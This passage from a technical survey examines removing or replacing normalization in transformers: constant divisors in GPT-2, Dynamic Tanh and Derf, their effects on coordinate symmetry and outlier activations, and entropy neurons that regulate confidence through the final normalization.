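An extra term in the loss evens out the lengths of the vectors:

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average over tokens of } (\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2$$

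Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s vector just before the final normalization, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text markers. This pulls the standard deviations of those unusual tokens towards the average, so that one constant works for every token. Heimersheim had instead given these tokens a second constant and switched them to the common one at the end. In their forum post, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues report that this switch almost always caused a spike in the loss from which the model didn't recover.

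Baroni and colleagues also changed how they choose $\bar\sigma$. Heimersheim measured it on 16 prompts before fine-tuning, but the true value drifts as the weights change, so Baroni and colleagues keep updating the average until they freeze each layer. Before these changes, training failed on GPT-2 Large and XL because the gradients exploded. Even with them, some runs failed, most often while the researchers were freezing the normalizations for the attention values.

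### What removal costs

Fine-tuning changes a model's loss even if LayerNorm stays, so Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned control models with LayerNorm for the same number of steps. The table gives the average loss in nats on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. The last column gives the difference on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied collection of text.

| Model | Control | Without LayerNorm | Difference | Difference on filtered Pile |
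|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

A loss difference of 0.025 means the model gives the correct next token about 2.5% less probability, on geometric average. The controls matter because the extra training itself lowers the loss. If the comparison were with the original GPT-2 Small, which has a loss of 3.101 on OpenWebText, removing LayerNorm would seem to improve predictions.

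Removing normalization makes the model slightly worse, which is acceptable for research but would be unattractive in a commercial model. Heimersheim's version of GPT-2 Small without normalization had a loss about 0.05 nats higher on The Pile. Scaling laws suggest that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would do similar damage. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL to remove normalization took only 26 GPU-hours and about 1% as much data as the original training.

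Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but the gap stayed roughly constant. They suggest that LayerNorm gives a small benefit that extra training can't replace, but they acknowledge in the forum post that the removal procedure could also be responsible. Comparing removal procedures is one way to distinguish these explanations.

The XL model also fails badly on some unusual text. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile is 130, compared with 2.47 for the control, and three sequences out of 10,000 cause nearly all of the difference. In each one, the failure starts at a tab, a form feed or another line break that comes right after a line break, in a combination that the fine-tuning data didn't contain. The loss on single tokens then reaches up to 5 million. The median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

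LayerNorm makes losses in the millions practically impossible. After folding, the vector that reaches the unembedding has length at most $\sqrt d$, so the scores of two tokens with unembedding vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ can differ by at most $\sqrt d\,\|u_i-u_j\|$, plus a fixed bias. With a constant divisor there is no such limit, so if an unfamiliar input makes the stream a thousand times longer, the score differences also grow about a thousandfold.

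### Removing all the layers together, but slowly

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove all the normalizations at the same time and still avoid a collapse. For RMSNorm, their layer computes

$$\alpha\,G\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} + (1-\alpha)\,c\,G'x$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are diagonal matrices of gains. The number $\alpha$ is the same in every layer and falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. When the fall begins, $G'$ is a copy of $G$, and the constant $c$ makes the two halves of the formula agree as closely as possible. This suggests that the earlier attempts failed because the change was sudden, and not because it affected every layer. Heimersheim's runs point the same way. One of them froze everything except the final normalization in a single step, with a second constant for first tokens, and still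 recovered to a loss of 3.13, compared with 3.00 for the best schedule.

The GPT-2 models stripped of all normalization by the gradual method had OpenWebText losses 0.056, 0.033 and 0.051 higher than Baroni and colleagues' controls for Small, Medium and XL, and 0.001 lower for Large. If the Large result holds up in repeated runs, the lasting gap that Baroni and colleagues found in that model came from their procedure, not from the lack of LayerNorm. The gradual XL model also had a loss of only 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, so removing normalization doesn't always cause the catastrophic failures.

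The final normalization is the hardest to remove. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, and the first is correct. The loss is 0.127. Without a final normalization, doubling the length of the stream doubles the scores and cuts the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. More generally, stretching the stream by a small fraction $\delta$ changes the loss by about

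$$\delta\Big(\sum_i p_i z_i - z_{\text{correct}}\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. This is negative whenever the correct token has the highest score, so training keeps pushing the vectors to grow. With a final normalization, stretching the stream has no effect on the loss.

Kanavalau and colleagues observed this growth in small models and stopped it with an extra loss term that pulls each vector's scale towards a fixed number. Baroni and colleagues use a term that pulls each scale towards the current average, which makes the scales more alike across tokens but lets the average drift.

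### Beyond GPT-2

The evidence for newer architectures comes from much smaller models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained transformers with RMSNorm and other current components on simple children's stories, and phased out the normalization during training. In models with 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing that one too raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. They note that they haven't tested models with the large outlier activations of modern language models, where a fixed divisor might fit less well.

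*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a GPT-2-sized model whose attention and activation functions differ from GPT-2's. The loss rose by only 0.0087 relative to the model before 5,000 further training steps. The increase would probably be larger relative to a control with the same extra training.

Somani wanted to prove statements about the model's behavior, and removing normalization makes one of them very simple. Without normalization, each next-token score is a linear function of the final stream, so changing every coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the difference between the scores of tokens $i$ and $j$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u_i - u_j$. If token $i$'s score exceeds the score of every other token $j$ by more than the bound for that pair, no such change can alter the prediction.

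Normalization layers can also be removed from image models. *DaMN* (Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues, 2026) deletes or moves them in models such as ViT-B and Swin-B to save time and energy.

Some researchers train models without normalization from the start, so they don't have to remove it later. One example is Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel (2024), a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Baroni and colleagues expect this approach to work only for small models, so they remove normalization from a model that is already trained.

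None of this work removes normalization from a large pretrained RMSNorm model such as Llama. Baroni and colleagues began adapting their method to Pythia, a 2023 model family, but ran out of time. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper has a narrower title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and their conference slides still list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

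### A stream with no fixed lengths or angles

With a constant divisor, a layer updates the stream like this:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + W_{\text{out}}\,f(Ax + a)$$

The matrix $A$ combines the reading weights, gains, mean subtraction and constant divisor, and $a$ is a bias. We can replace the stream $x$ with $y = Px$ for any invertible matrix $P$. The weights change as they did for rotations, with $P$ in place of $Q$ and $P^{-1}$ in place of $Q^\top$, so every layer reads $AP^{-1}Px = Ax$ as before. $P$ doesn't have to be a rotation because the proof for rotations needed lengths to stay the same only at the normalization step, which is now gone. The earlier thought experiment, in which any invertible matrix could transform the word embeddings, therefore holds exactly for these models.

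The MLP block from the earlier worked example illustrates this once its divisor is fixed at 5. The matrix $P$ sends $(a,b)$ to $(a-b,b)$, which is not a rotation.

| Step | Original model | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (3, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| After division by 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 0.8) |
| Reading weights of neuron 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Reading weights of neuron 2 | (5, −5) | (5, 0) |
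| Neurons before ReLU | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Writing weights of neuron 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output of the block | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Stream after the addition | (9, 7) | (2, 7) |

Applying $P$ to $(9,7)$ gives $(2,7)$, so the two models agree. If the block divided by the actual norm, the divisor in the new coordinates would be 4.12 instead of 5, and the neurons would get 3.64 and $-1.21$.

Without normalization, we can even shift the whole residual stream by a constant vector $v$, by adding $v$ to every token's embedding and adjusting the biases of the layers and the unembedding to cancel it. Normalization would prevent this because the shift changes the norm by a different amount for each input.

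In GPT-2 Small, van Nierop counted 293,761 redundant parameters from rotations of the stream. Allowing any invertible change of coordinates in the same 767 dimensions raises this to 588,289. (There is still no layer that reads the all-ones direction, but $P$ can turn it into any other direction.) OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 would regain even more freedom if their output norms divided by a constant, because the writing matrices could then absorb the gains that currently tie these models to their coordinate axes.

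Many common measurements of the stream therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In the example, the first stream vector has length 5 in one version and 4.12 in the other. Cosine similarities and the directions in which activations vary most can also change. Somani's guarantee depends on the coordinates too, because it limits each one separately. If $u_i - u_j$ is $(3,4)$, the absolute values of its entries sum to 7. Rotating this vector to $(5,0)$ reduces the sum to 5, so the same model would seem to tolerate changes 40% larger.

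Inner products between reading and writing weights don't depend on the coordinates, because $P$ cancels. For example, the inner product of neuron 1's reading and writing weights is 10 in both versions. A component's direct effect on the next-token scores doesn't depend on the coordinates either, for the same reason.

Keeping even one normalization fixes lengths and angles again. Kanavalau and colleagues recommend keeping the final one. The resulting model allows only the rotations that an ordinary pre-norm model allows, plus one common rescaling, because all the layers share one residual stream and must use coordinates that the final normalization permits.

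The architecture has this freedom, but the trained activations may still favor particular coordinates. Baroni and colleagues start from GPT-2's weights and fine-tune for a few hundred steps with an optimizer that may favor the axes, so there's little reason to expect any existing alignment with them to disappear.

### Do findings carry over to the original model?

Heimersheim proposes studying the normalization-free GPT-2 for its own sake, because fully understanding any capable language model would be a major success. How closely it resembles the original becomes important only when researchers use it to draw conclusions about GPT-2. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings would transfer, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution because the two models are internally similar but not identical.

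Some of GPT-2's mechanisms use the divisor, so they can't work the same way without normalization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that in GPT-2 the variance inside LayerNorm acts as an if-then condition on a token's position. A larger divisor at some positions weakens the layer's input there, and a constant divisor can't vary this effect by position. Baroni and colleagues also found that removing normalization makes the models overconfident, disables neurons that regulate confidence and eliminates the unusually long vectors at first tokens.

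The abstract of their 2025 paper concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The small loss in performance after removing it doesn't justify that conclusion. Replacing all the divisors in the original GPT-2 with constants, without retraining, breaks the model, so it clearly relies on the original divisors. Fine-tuning shows that a similar model can learn to work without them, perhaps by performing the same function in another way. The abstract of the conference version claims, more defensibly, that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models.

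Heimersheim similarly argues that analysts probably miss little by using a frozen scale. The success of removal is only indirect evidence about how accurate a frozen scale is, because the two methods set the scale differently. A frozen scale usually keeps each token's own divisor from a real forward pass, so it reproduces the original output exactly until someone changes the residual stream. Removal uses one constant for every token and relies on fine-tuning to recover the lost performance.

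Researchers can test an apparently important mechanism found in an altered model by intervening on the same components in the original. If the results differ, the fine-tuned controls help to explain why. If the original has a mechanism that both the altered model and the control lack, fine-tuning probably changed it. If only the altered model lacks it, the removal procedure is the more likely cause.

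## What happens when an elementwise function replaces normalization?

Constant divisors work as a late replacement in a model that was trained with normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained transformers from the start with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Their Dynamic Tanh (DyT) computes

$$\text{DyT}(x)_i = g_i\tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

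Each DyT layer learns one number $\alpha$, plus the usual gain and bias for every coordinate. Tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and $-1$, so it limits extreme values without computing a norm. Unlike dividing by the norm, applying tanh to each coordinate also ties the model to its coordinate axes.

### Why tanh resembles normalization

Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in trained image and speech models. In later layers the points formed an S-shaped curve much like tanh, with about 99% of them in the nearly linear middle. LayerNorm is linear within one token, so each token's points lie on a straight line, but tokens with extreme values have a larger standard deviation and therefore a flatter line.

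Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derives this shape from RMSNorm without gains. Separating a coordinate's own square from the rest gives

$$y_i = \sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{r_i^2 + x_i^2}}, \qquad r_i^2 = \sum_{k\neq i} x_k^2$$

If three coordinates of a four-dimensional vector are 1, raising the fourth, $x_i$, from 1 to 3 to 10 raises $y_i$ from 1 to 1.73 to 1.97, and $y_i$ never reaches 2. Replacing $r_i^2$ with a constant $\beta$ gives an elementwise function, which Stollenwerk calls DyISRU.

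Tanh comes from doing the same to the derivatives of RMSNorm,

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\Big(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\Big)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Deleting the entries with $i \neq j$ and holding the norm at a constant $c$ leaves an equation whose solution is $\sqrt d\tanh(x_i/c)$.

Both derivations lose the rotation symmetry when they drop each output's dependence on the other coordinates, because the choice of axes determines what those coordinates are. A function can squash large values and still keep the symmetry. For example, replacing $x_i^2$ with $\|x\|^2$ in DyISRU gives $\sqrt d\,x_i/\sqrt{\beta + \|x\|^2}$, which is RMSNorm with a large epsilon and commutes with every rotation.

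### A cube instead of a sphere

Take $x = (3,4)$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, gains of 1 and no bias, and turn it by 45 degrees.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Turn, then tanh | (−0.71, 4.95) | (−0.34, 0.99) |
| Tanh, then turn | (0.91, 0.96) | (−0.04, 1.32) |

The results differ, and no other value of $\alpha$ would make them agree, since tanh can't produce 1.32. Swapping the coordinates commutes with tanh because both coordinates go through the same function. Flipping a coordinate's sign also commutes with tanh because tanh is odd, meaning $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. For example, $(-3,4)$ gives $(-0.91, 0.96)$.

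Dividing by the norm puts vectors on a sphere, which every rotation maps onto itself. Tanh instead puts them inside a cube whose faces are perpendicular to the coordinate axes. The only linear maps that send this cube onto itself are those that reorder the coordinates, flip their signs, or do both.

This also rules out a repair by the reading weights. Suppose the new coordinates are $y = Px$ for some invertible matrix $P$. With the gains folded in and biases left out, the new weights must satisfy

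$$W'\tanh(\alpha' P x) = W\tanh(\alpha x) \quad\text{for every } x$$

If $W$ discards no directions, some matrix $B$ satisfies $\tanh(\alpha x) = B\tanh(\alpha' P x)$. As $x$ varies, both tanh vectors fill the same cube, so $B$ maps the cube onto itself and can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. $B$ therefore commutes with tanh, so $\alpha x = \alpha' BPx$. This means $P$ also only reorders coordinates and flips signs, apart from a common scale factor that the change from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$ cancels.

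*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives the same symmetry group when tanh is used as an ordinary activation function. DyT therefore gives the residual stream the kind of privileged axes that MLP neurons have. Godfrey and colleagues prove for ReLU that the symmetry group alone determines the directions of the axes. The same is true for tanh, because the axes are the only lines that every combination of sign flips leaves in place.

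Folding the gains restores equivariance under every rotation in a pre-norm RMSNorm model. In a DyT model, the elementwise tanh remains after folding, so the function itself still depends on the axes. The functions computed by OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 also depend on the axes.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the activations. For small $z$, $\tanh(z)$ is about $z - z^3/3$. The linear term commutes with every rotation, so only the cubic term breaks the symmetry. At $z = 0.2$, $\tanh(z)$ is 1.3% below $z$, and at $z = 1$ it is 24% below. A DyT model whose activations stayed near zero would be almost rotation-invariant.

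### Does it work as well as normalization?

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The final training loss with DyT was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the two smaller models and the same in the two larger ones. The DyT and RMSNorm versions had identical average scores on 15 tasks, to three decimal places, at every size. Replacing RMSNorm with DyT also cut the 7-billion-parameter model's inference time by 7.8%.

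The language models needed more adjustment than the image models. Zhu and colleagues added a learned scale after the embedding and tuned the starting value of $\alpha$, which had to be smaller in wider models. When they removed the squashing function, tanh, from image models and kept only $\alpha$, training diverged, so a linear layer couldn't replace normalization from the start of training in these experiments.

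Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function and settled on Derf:

$$\text{Derf}(x)_i = g_i\,\text{erf}(\alpha x_i + s) + b_i$$

Here erf is another S-shaped function, a rescaled version of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution, and $s$ is a learned shift shared by all coordinates.

| Model and measure | LayerNorm | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
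| ViT-B, image classification accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, image classification accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, image generation error (FID) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| GPT-2 Small, validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

Their search included DyISRU's curve, which imitates RMSNorm more closely than tanh does in Stollenwerk's simulations. It reached 82.3% on ViT-B, the same as LayerNorm but lower than tanh and erf, so a closer imitation of normalization isn't necessarily a better replacement. Clipping each coordinate to the range from $-1$ to 1 also reached 82.3%.

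Chen and colleagues attribute Derf's advantage to better generalization, because it fits the training data slightly worse than normalization does in every model they tested. Better generalization would help most when a model is trained on the same images many times. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and Derf only ties with LayerNorm on GPT-2.

The shift $s$ reduces the symmetry further, because erf with a nonzero shift is no longer odd. With $\alpha = s = 0.5$, an input of 1 gives 0.84 but $-1$ gives 0. Flipping every input sign still flips every output sign if $s$ changes sign too, so in Derf, as in LayerNorm, signs can only be flipped all together. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyzes Derf without the shift, which still allows individual flips.

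Other groups have had less success with DyT in language models. Qiu and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter DyT model diverged at their usual learning rate. It converged only at about a ninth of that rate, with a loss of 2.216 compared with 1.964 for the RMSNorm model. Tuning may account for part of the gap, since they searched over learning rates, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that the starting value of $\alpha$ matters. Adding learned gates to attention and after each DyT layer reduced the loss to 1.969, which is 0.018 above that of a normalized model with similar gates.

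Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model and got an average accuracy of 49.9% with DyT and 50.3% with RMSNorm. They had to tune the size of the initial weights because other sizes did much worse. A method that rescales weights during training raised the DyT model to 50.3%, which they describe as a recovery to the baseline. But the same method raised the RMSNorm model to 52.5%, so when both models use it, DyT scores about two points lower.

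### Outliers become much smaller

Three groups measured the largest activation in models trained with and without DyT. The third measurement comes from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Jiachen Zhu, with the DyT and Derf papers.

| Source | Parameters | Largest activation, RMSNorm | Largest activation, DyT | Quality, RMSNorm and DyT |
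|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and colleagues | 1 billion | 1,416 | 47 | accuracy 50.3% and 49.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 6,000 | 73 | loss 1.964 and 2.216 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 3,818 | 153 | perplexity 10.1 and 10.0 |

Under RMSNorm, a large entry shrinks all the others. RMSNorm leaves $(1,1,1,1)$ unchanged but turns $(1,1,1,100)$ into about $(0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2)$. DyT instead applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry separately, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it turns each 1 into about 0.46, regardless of the fourth entry. A huge entry is therefore much less useful to a DyT model.

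According to Sun and colleagues, such spikes in normalized models turn the first token into a nearly constant vector, which attention heads can use as a default target. The DyT model still concentrated attention on the first token without the spikes. Sun and colleagues' measure of this concentration rose from 46% to 61%, although Owen and colleagues saw the concentration weaken in their smaller model.

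The largest activation may come from a spike at a single token rather than from an outlier coordinate. Qiu and colleagues' models with gated attention allow a better comparison of outlier coordinates, because gated attention suppresses most of the single-token spikes. The largest activation in these models was 2,800 with RMSNorm and 32 with DyT. The DyT model again had a lower learning rate, which can also shrink outliers, but probably not by this much. When Sun and colleagues cut the learning rate of their normalized model to a quarter of its original value, the largest activation fell only from 3,818 to 1,447.

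DyT keeps the per-coordinate gains and adds a much stronger dependence on the axes, yet the outliers shrink by a factor of 25 or more. So a privileged basis in the architecture isn't enough to produce huge outliers, and the division step in normalization seems to contribute to their size.

Nobody seems to have published the kurtosis of a DyT model's residual stream. The closest evidence comes from Owen and colleagues, who found that the largest activation was about 26 times the median magnitude with DyT and 1,770 times with RMSNorm. In a million Gaussian numbers, the largest is only about 7 times the median magnitude. The DyT activations therefore still have heavy tails, but differences in vector length between tokens or layers could cause them without any alignment with the axes.

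### What an analyst gains and loses

DyT removes the shared denominator. In the earlier example of a neuron that reads only the first coordinate, adding $(0,4)$ to a stream of $(3,0)$ lowered the neuron's value from 5 to 3. With DyT's tanh and $\alpha = 0.5$, the neuron's value is 4.53 with or without the addition.

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, chose DyT for this reason. They use sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation vector as a combination of a few active features, and one of their methods needs the derivative of each feature after an MLP block with respect to each feature before it. LayerNorm makes every output depend on every input, which they found too expensive to handle. DyT's matrix of derivatives is diagonal, so they fine-tuned a model with 216,000 parameters to use DyT instead. (Their formula gives each coordinate its own $\alpha$. This also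 allows individual coordinates to be rescaled, but the axes stay privileged.)

The drawback is that contributions to the same coordinate no longer add linearly. If two components each write $(3,0)$, the neuron's value is 4.53 with one of them and 4.98 with both, so the second seems to contribute almost nothing. An analyst can make an RMSNorm layer linear by freezing one divisor per token. Doing the same for DyT requires freezing a separate ratio for each coordinate, which means 4,096 numbers per token in a stream of width 4,096.

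DyT also changes a vector's direction by an amount that depends on the vector's length. RMSNorm gives the same output for $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$, but tanh with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(0.91, 0.96)$ and $(1.00, 1.00)$. As a vector gets longer, DyT's output moves towards a corner of the cube. An analyst who looks for features as fixed directions can therefore rely on RMSNorm, but not DyT, to preserve them.

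Baroni and colleagues accept that DyT is preferable to LayerNorm for some purposes, but object that it is "still a non-linear function whose role we don't understand". They prefer a constant divisor, which makes each component's direct effect on the next-token scores exactly additive. Their objection is strongest for activations in the curved part of tanh, where the model may be using the curve to compute something. If nearly all activations in a trained model stayed in the straight part, a linear approximation would introduce little error. Measuring how many activations fall in the curved part would therefore show how serious the objection is for a given model.

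No published work seems to have tested whether individual residual-stream coordinates are easier to interpret in DyT models. In theory, we can expect some improvement, because a feature on its own axis passes through tanh unaffected by the others, while features that share coordinates change the slope of tanh for each other. Training should therefore tend to separate them. This pressure may be weak if activations stay small, since tanh is nearly linear there, and MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated features even though they are under similar pressure.

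Repeating Godfrey and colleagues' rotation experiment on language models would directly test whether DyT encourages interpretable axes. If it does, rotating the residual stream should reduce the share of interpretable units more in a DyT transformer than in an otherwise identical RMSNorm one.

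## What does the division compute if it favours no axes?

Dividing by the norm is a nonlinear operation that treats all directions alike and never turns a vector. The weights on either side of it don't have to be symmetric. They pick out particular directions in the residual stream, and the division makes the components along those directions affect one another.

### Stretching and folding

Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post by Eric Winsor, describes two operations that a network can build from a linear layer followed by division by the norm. Suppose a model represents temperature by a vector of length 1 whose first coordinate runs from −1 (very cold) to 1 (very hot). Before the division, stretching multiplies the first coordinate by a large factor (5 in the table), while folding instead adds a constant to it (2 in the table).

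| Temperature | Input vector | First coordinate after stretching | First coordinate after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cold | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| Cold | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.97 | 0.87 |
| Normal | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Hot | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Very hot | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Stretching pushes cold and hot towards −1 and 1, so it is roughly like taking the sign of a number. Folding is more like taking an absolute value, because it gives both extremes the same output and everything in between a lower one. The shift moves $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, which have the same direction, so the division makes them equal.

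Folding needs the constant because $n(-x) = -n(x)$. Without the constant, a linear function of the normalized vector changes sign when the input does, but an absolute value must stay the same. In a transformer, a bias can provide the constant.

Stretching or shifting along the temperature direction gives the same results whether or not that direction is a coordinate axis. ReLU, by contrast, acts on each coordinate separately and always bends at zero.

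### How much can a network compute this way?

The exclusive-or function (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It is a standard test of nonlinearity because no straight line separates the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) solve XOR with division by the norm as the only nonlinear step. They rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, replace the second coordinate with 0.5, and divide each resulting vector by its norm.

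| Input | XOR | After rotation | Second coordinate set to 0.5 | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.58) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.5) | (−0.82, 0.58) |

The second coordinate is now 1 for one class and 0.58 for the other. This is another fold, but this one is exactly symmetric because the constant is at right angles to the data.

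Ni and colleagues prove that a network of linear layers and LayerNorms, with three neurons per layer, can correctly classify any $m$ distinct samples, however they are labelled. It needs three neurons because centering removes one dimension, leaving the normalized outputs on a circle. The construction places all the samples on a line, then repeatedly picks two with the same label and folds the line at their midpoint so that they land on the same point. Each fold reduces the number of distinct points by at least one, so two classes need at most $m-2$ folds. With more classes, a fold could merge samples with different labels. Extra normalizations prevent this, and the total depth is still at most $2m$.

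They also show that if a network of this kind has $L$ LayerNorms, its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way, is at least $L+2$. The VC dimension therefore grows with depth even though the network has no activation functions.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. The Conjecture post gives some evidence that training can, at least in tiny networks. A network three neurons wide, with division by the norm as its activation function, learned to separate two interleaved spirals. A deeper network nearly separated two classes on a sphere divided into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. The loss fell in sudden drops, and one suggested reason is that points move very fast just before a fold is complete. For example, adding 0.9 to the first coordinate of $(-1,0)$ and then normalizing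 gives $(-1,0)$, but adding 1.1 gives $(1,0)$.

It is harder to use the division for nonlinear computation in a wide residual stream. If a feature accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, removing it changes the divisor by only 0.5%, so the layer is almost linear in that feature. Only a component that makes up a large share of the vector has much influence through the division. Language models do contain such components, including the outputs of certain neurons with very large output weights and a few extreme activations.

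### Neurons that lower confidence by raising the norm

Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 have large writing weights but hardly any direct effect on which token the model predicts. This is odd because training usually includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and should shrink any that serve no purpose. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these "entropy neurons" act through the final normalization. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy.)

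Entropy neurons write almost entirely into directions of the stream that barely affect the unembedding's output. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so it could use every direction of the stream. But its singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, drop almost to zero at around the 755th, which leaves roughly a dozen directions with little effect on the scores. Writing into these directions makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the scores move closer together.

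We can reuse the earlier example of a neuron that depends only on the first coordinate, replacing the neuron's value with a token's score. Suppose there are only two tokens. The first token's score is 5 times the first coordinate after division, and the second token's score is always 0. An entropy neuron adds $(0,4)$ before the division, and neither score uses the second coordinate.

| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
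|---|---|---|
| Stream | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| After division by the norm | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Scores | 5 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Probability of the first token | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Loss if the first token is correct | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Loss if the second token is correct | 5.007 | 3.049 |

The first token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower. This raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it a lot when the prediction is wrong. With these numbers, the average loss falls if the model is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

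To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They repeated the measurement with the final LayerNorm's denominator held at its original value. The two results didn't differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained with the denominator fixed.

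They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on mean subtraction. It doesn't depend on the coordinate axes either, because it uses directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and those directions rotate with the rest of the model.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to work as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and prevents loss spikes when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue with "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

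The neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of text, repeated them once, and averaged over 100 such sequences. GPT-2 became much more confident in its predictions during the second copy. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to a further 70%. Disabling three induction heads, the attention heads that detect and continue repeated text, returned the neuron's activation nearly to its first-copy level. So the neuron limits how confident the model becomes when these heads detect repetition.

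### Confidence in models without normalization

If entropy neurons work through the denominator, they should stop working once it is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm. They found the same top three entropy neurons in the original model, the fine-tuned control that kept LayerNorm, and the version without it. All three neurons still had large writing weights.

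Replacing the three activations with their averages lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% but changed its loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, since the neurons had barely changed.

The GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original's error as 0.0019, but the interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

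The three disabled neurons can explain only part of this. Averaging them out in the original lowers its entropy by about 0.09, roughly a quarter of the difference. Some of the rest may come from the fine-tuning itself, which also weakened the neurons in the control. GPT-2 XL shows why the control matters:

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control with LayerNorm | 2.358 | 0.022 |
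| Without LayerNorm | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The XL model without LayerNorm is more confident than the original but less confident than the control, so removing LayerNorm can't explain the increase. Its calibration still got slightly worse.

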